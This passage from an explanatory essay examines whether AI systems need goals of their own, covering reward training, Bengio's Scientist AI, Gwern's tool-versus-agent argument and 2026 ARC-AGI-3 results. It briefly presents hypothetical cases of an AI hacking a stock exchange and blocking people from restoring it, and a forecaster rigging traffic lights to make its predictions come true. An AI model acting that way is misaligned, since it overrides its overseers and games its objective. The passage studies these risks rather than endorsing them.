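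They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. The problems came in four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 at each level, and all were too long to solve with ordinary steps. Within 16 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, respectively. The model it started from rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut in seven of the nine circuits tested, although its training had never demonstrated or required it, so it had apparently learned an operation and not just a list of strings.

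Yang's point about length applies here too. These problems were hard because the answer had to be short, and with more room the base model might have solved many of them by the long route. But the shortcuts were new behaviours the network could reuse. They are good evidence that it combined known skills into new units, much as a chess player learns to see a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single unit.

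### Forming a concept that was absent

A shortcut from "bae" to "a" adds nothing to the two original rules. A new concept would let the model make a distinction that it could not make with its existing features, as when the corridor agent learned to tell the lit cell from the dark one. There is little evidence so far that reward training gives language models new concepts. *OMEGA* (2025) tested reward-trained models on mathematics problems that required a qualitatively different strategy from the one they had practised, and in most settings their accuracy stayed near zero. This was arguably an easier test than learning a new concept, because a new strategy can use existing concepts.

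Supplying the missing idea during training does not obviously help either. Yang took physics problems that a model with 8 billion parameters almost never solved and tried five ways of telling it which physical principle and quantities mattered. This changed how the model behaved during training, but Yang could not show that it did better on new problems than a model given ordinary reward training. The experiment was small, so it is weak evidence that supplying the idea cannot help.

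Success in k attempts is also the wrong measure for this claim. A model can write a correct answer by luck without having the relevant concept, and a failure does not show which concept it lacked. A better experiment would train a network from scratch, as Abdulsalam's group did, in a world where the researchers control what it could have learned.

For example, a simulated room could contain two kinds of blocks that look identical. Blocks of the same kind slide apart when they touch, and blocks of different kinds stay together. In the first stage, the network would learn to predict what happens in rooms where blocks never touch, so the two kinds would behave identically. In the reward stage, it could push blocks together and observe the result. It would then have to predict whether two blocks that had never touched would slide apart. If A slides away from B and B slides away from C, then all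 three are of the same kind, so A and C will slide apart too. Random guesses would be right half the time, so the network would earn some rewards from the start. The researchers would measure its accuracy over many pairs.

High accuracy alone would not show that the network had learned to represent a block's kind, because it might work through its record of collisions afresh for each question. The researchers would therefore check whether a simple classifier could read the kind from the network's internal activity after the reward stage but not before, with the network given the same record of pushes both times. They would also alter that activity to represent the other kind and see whether the answers changed to match. Finally, they would test whether the network could use the distinction in a new task, such as sorting all the blocks into two piles.

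Finally, a second copy of the network would learn to predict the outcomes in the same records, without any reward. If only the rewarded copy learned to represent the kinds, reward would have formed a concept that prediction had not. If both copies did, the concept would have come from the experience of pushing blocks together, just as experience explained how the kitchen robot first opened a drawer.

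## Can a system be generally capable without goals of its own?

The reward-trained models in the last section worked on problems that people had chosen, and between problems they did nothing. How much such a system could do depends on what it lacks. A *goal-free* system describes, predicts and answers questions but pursues no goals, and people decide what to do with its answers. A *goal-taking* system pursues whatever goal a person gives it and then stops. A system has goals of its own in the full sense only if it pursues some that nobody assigned and returns to them after finishing the tasks it was given. Someone could doubt that a goal-free system would be very capable and still expect a goal-taking one to do anything that people can do.

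### Intelligence without drives

Hawkins, who compares the neocortex to a map, believes that a machine without drives could be highly intelligent and would be safe. He argues that engineers would have to add drives deliberately. Some people fear that a machine might pursue its first instruction and refuse to stop, but Hawkins thinks this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept one request and ignore every later one, and control enough of the world's communications, production and transport to keep people from stopping it.

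But Hawkins also wants machines that work. He writes that nobody would send robotic builders to Mars only to have them lie about in the sun. Byrnes agrees that drives are separate from intelligence, but objects that safety becomes an open problem as soon as somebody adds the drives the building work needs. He imagines a machine that runs a company and whose only goal is a higher share price. It makes good decisions for a year or two while learning how to break into the stock exchange's computers, set the price to infinity and prevent anyone from restoring the system. It has a reason to ignore later requests, because obeying them would lower the share price. Hawkins's claim therefore applies much better to a machine without goals than to the builders he would send to Mars.

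A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a capable system without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty, so the system's answers are probabilities.

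The group would train the system to explain what people do instead of imitating it. If the data include a thousand advertisements claiming that a pill cures colds, a model that imitates text may well repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would treat the advertisements as events with causes, such as the seller's wish to make money, and could give the claim a low probability.

A system's answers can still affect the world, as when an election forecast influences voters. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect. They would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, so that training could not reward an answer for its consequences.

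They argue that science could use such a system without any reinforcement learning agent, because probabilities are enough to design an experiment. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Both predict a fever, so taking the patient's temperature wouldn't help the doctor choose between them. A blood test would be positive 90 per cent of the time under one theory and 10 per cent of the time under the other. After either result, one theory has a probability of 0.9, and the doctor's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.47. The system can report from its probabilities alone that the blood test is more informative, and the doctor decides whether to do it.

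The system could also check an agent's actions. If an agent proposed to delete a folder, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would destroy something important, and block the deletion if the probability was above a limit people had set.

The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan, and it doesn't claim that a goal-free system could do everything. It says that many of the tasks people perform require agency. For example, a Scientist AI might explain as well as anyone how to run a hospital, but someone else would have to run it.

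### Choosing what to learn from

An older version of the idea is the *tool AI*, which Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will replace such tools, partly for commercial reasons. If a person takes up half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading, so a firm that removes the person gains an advantage.

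Besides this argument about what people will buy, Gwern argues that a system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments will learn better than one that takes what it is given.

Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings, and a motor runs at every setting up to some limit and fails above it. A learner that receives results for random settings can be sure of the limit only when it has seen both the last setting that works and the first that fails. On average this takes about 1,500 results. A learner that chooses its own tests can find the limit in ten, by testing the middle of the remaining range each time and ruling out half of it. The two learners may be equally good at drawing conclusions, but the one that chooses its tests gets far more informative data.

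Gwern finds opportunities for choice at every level of a neural network. While computing an answer, a network can concentrate on part of the input and spend longer on hard cases. During training, a program can select the most useful examples, such as more cats for a network trained on 99 examples of dogs and one of a cat. Another program can search for a better network design. A system can also act to obtain data that nobody has collected. Such data is useful because recordings of competent people contain few of the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on those recordings may not learn how to respond after making one.

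The essay also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent could always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better whenever some other action helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but it would be more useful to compare systems that engineers can train with the same resources. Learning to choose also takes data and computing power, and Gwern accepts that training an agent can cost much more.

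### Habits of thought

For a month or two, Byrnes was keen on building a powerful, goal-free tool trained only by self-supervised learning, in effect a cortex without rewards, and he wrote essays in its favour. He later decided that it would not provide the safety guarantees he had expected. He also came to doubt that people would be satisfied with it, because they want robots and a world without work. In his view, only solid proof that agents would cause a catastrophe could persuade everybody to do without them.

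His main reason was that he stopped believing such a system could be competent enough to help with really hard problems, including making agents safe. In his account, ideas in the cortex compete both by predicting correctly, as theories do in science, and by leading to reward, as products do in a market. Without reward, a learner can't choose among self-fulfilling predictions, including predictions about what it will think next.

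For example, a student might have two habits for hard geometry problems: drawing a diagram, which works six times in ten, and rereading the question, which works one time in ten. Learning to predict accurately can't make the student favour either habit, but a reward for solutions would strengthen the habit of drawing a diagram. Byrnes grants that a system without rewards can answer some tricky questions immediately, as GPT-3 did. But he thinks harder questions require breaking problems down, brainstorming and giving up on dead ends, and that a system needs reward to learn when to do these things.

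A predictor might manage without rewards in two ways. It could learn that diagrams lead to solutions more often than rereading does, although something would still have to make it favor solutions, perhaps a user's request for one. It could also imitate the habits of good problem-solvers, whose writing is in its training data. The experiment in the last section that inserted a reward-trained model's choices into a base model's answers suggests that imitation can supply most of the habits, while reward teaches the model when to use them. This supports Byrnes's view of what reward does, but it also suggests that a system without rewards could do more than he feared. He is tentative about the argument and says he does not want to discourage people from looking for a way to do without rewards.

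### Goals that concern only the learner's own knowledge

Gwern and Byrnes give good reasons to think that a capable learner needs some standard for choosing what to compute. But this standard doesn't have to rank anything outside the learner. The student is rewarded for solving a problem, and the learner with the dial only needs to prefer the test that most reduces its uncertainty. Neither standard depends on what happens to the motor or who uses the proof. A defender of goal-free systems can therefore reply that a goal about what to compute is much narrower than a goal about the world.

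Whether this reply succeeds depends on how far the effects of the choice reach:

| What the system chooses | A standard that could guide it | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| How long to work on a question | Accuracy of the answer, minus the cost of computing | The present calculation |
| Which stored examples to learn from | Expected fall in prediction error | What the system knows later |
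| Which experiment to run | Expected information gain | The outside world |

The reply is convincing for calculations and stored examples. It is weaker for experiments, because judging them only by the information they yield leaves out any harm they do. For example, the most informative dose of a new drug might be dangerous.

Rewarding a system for accuracy may also give it an incentive to interfere with whatever it predicts. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a system can make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling their subjects. A traffic forecaster that also controlled the lights could make perfect forecasts by keeping every light red. Even a system that only gives advice can affect what it predicts. The essay points out that Google Maps changes the traffic when thousands of drivers follow its directions.

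Bengio's group would avoid this by leaving the experiments to people and not training the system on the effects of its answers. This is slower. The learner with the dial would have to wait for a person only ten times, but a robot learning to walk could not wait for approval before every step. So a learner whose only goals concern its own knowledge seems possible, and it might be an excellent scientific adviser. A system that does things for people has to take on goals about the world, and it is not yet known whether it can get all of them from the people it works for.

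### Games without instructions

A system that takes its goals from people would be much less useful if they had to explain every goal in detail. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of whether a system can do without such explanations. The foundation runs puzzle competitions meant to measure general intelligence, and it commissioned 135 small computer games for this test, most of which it keeps private.

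The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the shapes are, what the keys do, or what completes a level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some things pursue aims. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

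The player does get some feedback, because each turn shows it the grid and its progress through the levels (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). A player that completes a level by accident can therefore see that it has done so and try to work out why.

The score measures how economically the player learns. For each level, the foundation takes a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, divides it by the player's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A player that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores

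(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25 per cent.

Because of the squaring and the weights, a system can complete some early levels slowly and still get a very low score. The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for use only if at least two of them completed every level, so an average person would not necessarily complete all the games.

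### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

Scores on one of the private sets of games rose very quickly during 2026. The March figure comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the verified July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and both September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Program around the model | Score |
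|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at release | March | Minimal | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard harness | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize considers the Standard score the fair one for comparing companies, so it is the one to compare with the earlier scores.

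The difference between Astra's two scores seems to come mostly from memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its record. Some of the earlier low scores must therefore have come from models losing track of what they had found out, rather than being unable to find it out.

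Memory is only part of the explanation, because Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness. Its notes there were unusually compact and recorded where each object was, what each control did and which moves to make next. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need more exploration than people, but says Astra has passed human performance on this measure.

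A company could train a model on many similar games, which is one reason for caution. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful, but it might still help. A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves later models almost no room to improve, so this test can't measure much further progress.

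### Working out a goal and adopting one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and says that an agent must decide what to aim for using its own intrinsic drive and cues from the game. High scores don't require such a drive, because the prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The designers wrote the winning condition into each game, and the model has to discover what it is.

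Discovering a game's goal is part of learning a world model. In the system built by Zeng and colleagues, the agent forms hypotheses about what counts as success and revises them as it plays, as it would a hypothesis about what a key does. A system can work out a goal without wanting to achieve it, just as a detective can work out which painting a burglar was after without wanting the painting.

Suppose a model has learned that a level ends when every block is blue. If the prompt were changed to ask for the game to last as long as possible, the model could use the same knowledge to leave one block red. As with the reward in the corridor, the change would reverse the ranking of outcomes without altering what the model knows.

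Researchers could also measure how much of the difficulty comes from finding the goal. *DiG-bench* (2026) compares a model's progress in discovery games with and without the rules, and rewrites the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to reduce the role of vision. A version that revealed only the winning condition would isolate the difficulty of working out the goal.

Astra's result still matters for the view that a general agent must choose its own goals. To win these games, a player has to explore, form provisional aims such as finding out what a key does, and drop them when they lead nowhere. This apparently required only an instruction to win, not curiosity or some other standing motive.

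The same division of labour appears in much larger tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer at Anthropic asked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This is the company's own account of a single experiment. If it is accurate, the engineer supplied the overall goal and the model worked out the subgoals.

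However, ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. An operating system is also familiar, with well-known standards for whether it works. A scientist deciding what to study for the next ten years gets no signal of success like the completion of a level, and there may be no correct choice.

### Agents left without a task

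Giving an agent no assignment might show whether it has any goals of its own. In the 18 runs Szeider describes, each agent was told in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. But it was also told that it was designed for continuous exploration and had to choose what to explore, so exploring was an assignment, though a very broad one.

One agent, based on OpenAI's o3 model, decided to build a store of knowledge and began with ant colonies. Ants lay chemical trails that lead other ants to food, and programmers have copied the method to find good routes. The agent proposed adding a negative trail that marks routes to avoid. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way to run code, so in the tenth and last cycle it checked the program by reasoning through it and found four errors.

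Nobody had suggested ants, and the project guided what the agent did from one cycle to the next, so by the definition used here the agent had a goal. It is less clear whether the agent was committed to that goal. An agent determined to find out if its program worked would have had an obvious reason to ask the human operator for a way to run it, but Szeider reports that no agent in any of the runs asked for greater abilities.

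The choice of activity depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about the agent's own nature. The experimenter had set the models to almost always pick the most probable next word, which makes similar runs less surprising, but Grok 4, with the same kind of setting, followed a different pattern in each of its three runs. Szeider thinks the differences probably reflect the models' training data and biases.

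A better test would interrupt the project with a week of ordinary work, then leave the agent alone again with its old notes in storage, where it would find them only if it looked. Experimenters could give other agents the notes of a project that a different model had begun. If agents looked for their own projects but neglected those begun by other models, this would be some evidence that they had adopted the goals. If they continued whichever project they found notes for, they would be acting like the models in the stock-trading experiment that inherited another model's drift.

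### Comparing readers, choosers and actors

Researchers could test how capable a goal-free system can be by training three copies of one network with equal computing power. The *reader* would learn from a fixed stream of text and measurements. The *chooser* would select examples from a stored collection and decide how long to work on each, using only its estimate of how much it would learn. The *actor* would run experiments in a simulated laboratory and receive rewards for results such as a material that withstands heat. All three would then answer questions from an area of science none had studied, and people would carry out any plan they proposed.

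If the reader did as well as the others, Gwern and Byrnes would be wrong about competence. If the chooser beat the reader and matched the actor, a capable learner would need goals about its own knowledge but none about the world. If the actor did best, the researchers would give the records of its experiments to a new reader and a new chooser. If they still did worse, the actor's advantage would have to come from pursuing results and not just from the data it gathered by doing so.

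None of these systems would have goals of its own in the full sense, because researchers would have set the questions and the rewards. To test whether such goals add anything, researchers could leave two groups of agents in a large simulated world for several months. One group would have a single broad instruction, to find out things useful to the people living there. The other would have no instruction, but its training would have given it lasting interests, for example through a reward for learning progress. Judges would assess the results without knowing which group had produced which work.

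If the instructed agents found equally good problems and solved them equally well, a one-sentence instruction from a person could replace an agent's own goals, at least as far as ability is concerned. If they kept to the most obvious reading of the instruction while the other agents began working on new subjects that the judges came to value, a system that only takes goals from people would lack something that general ability requires.
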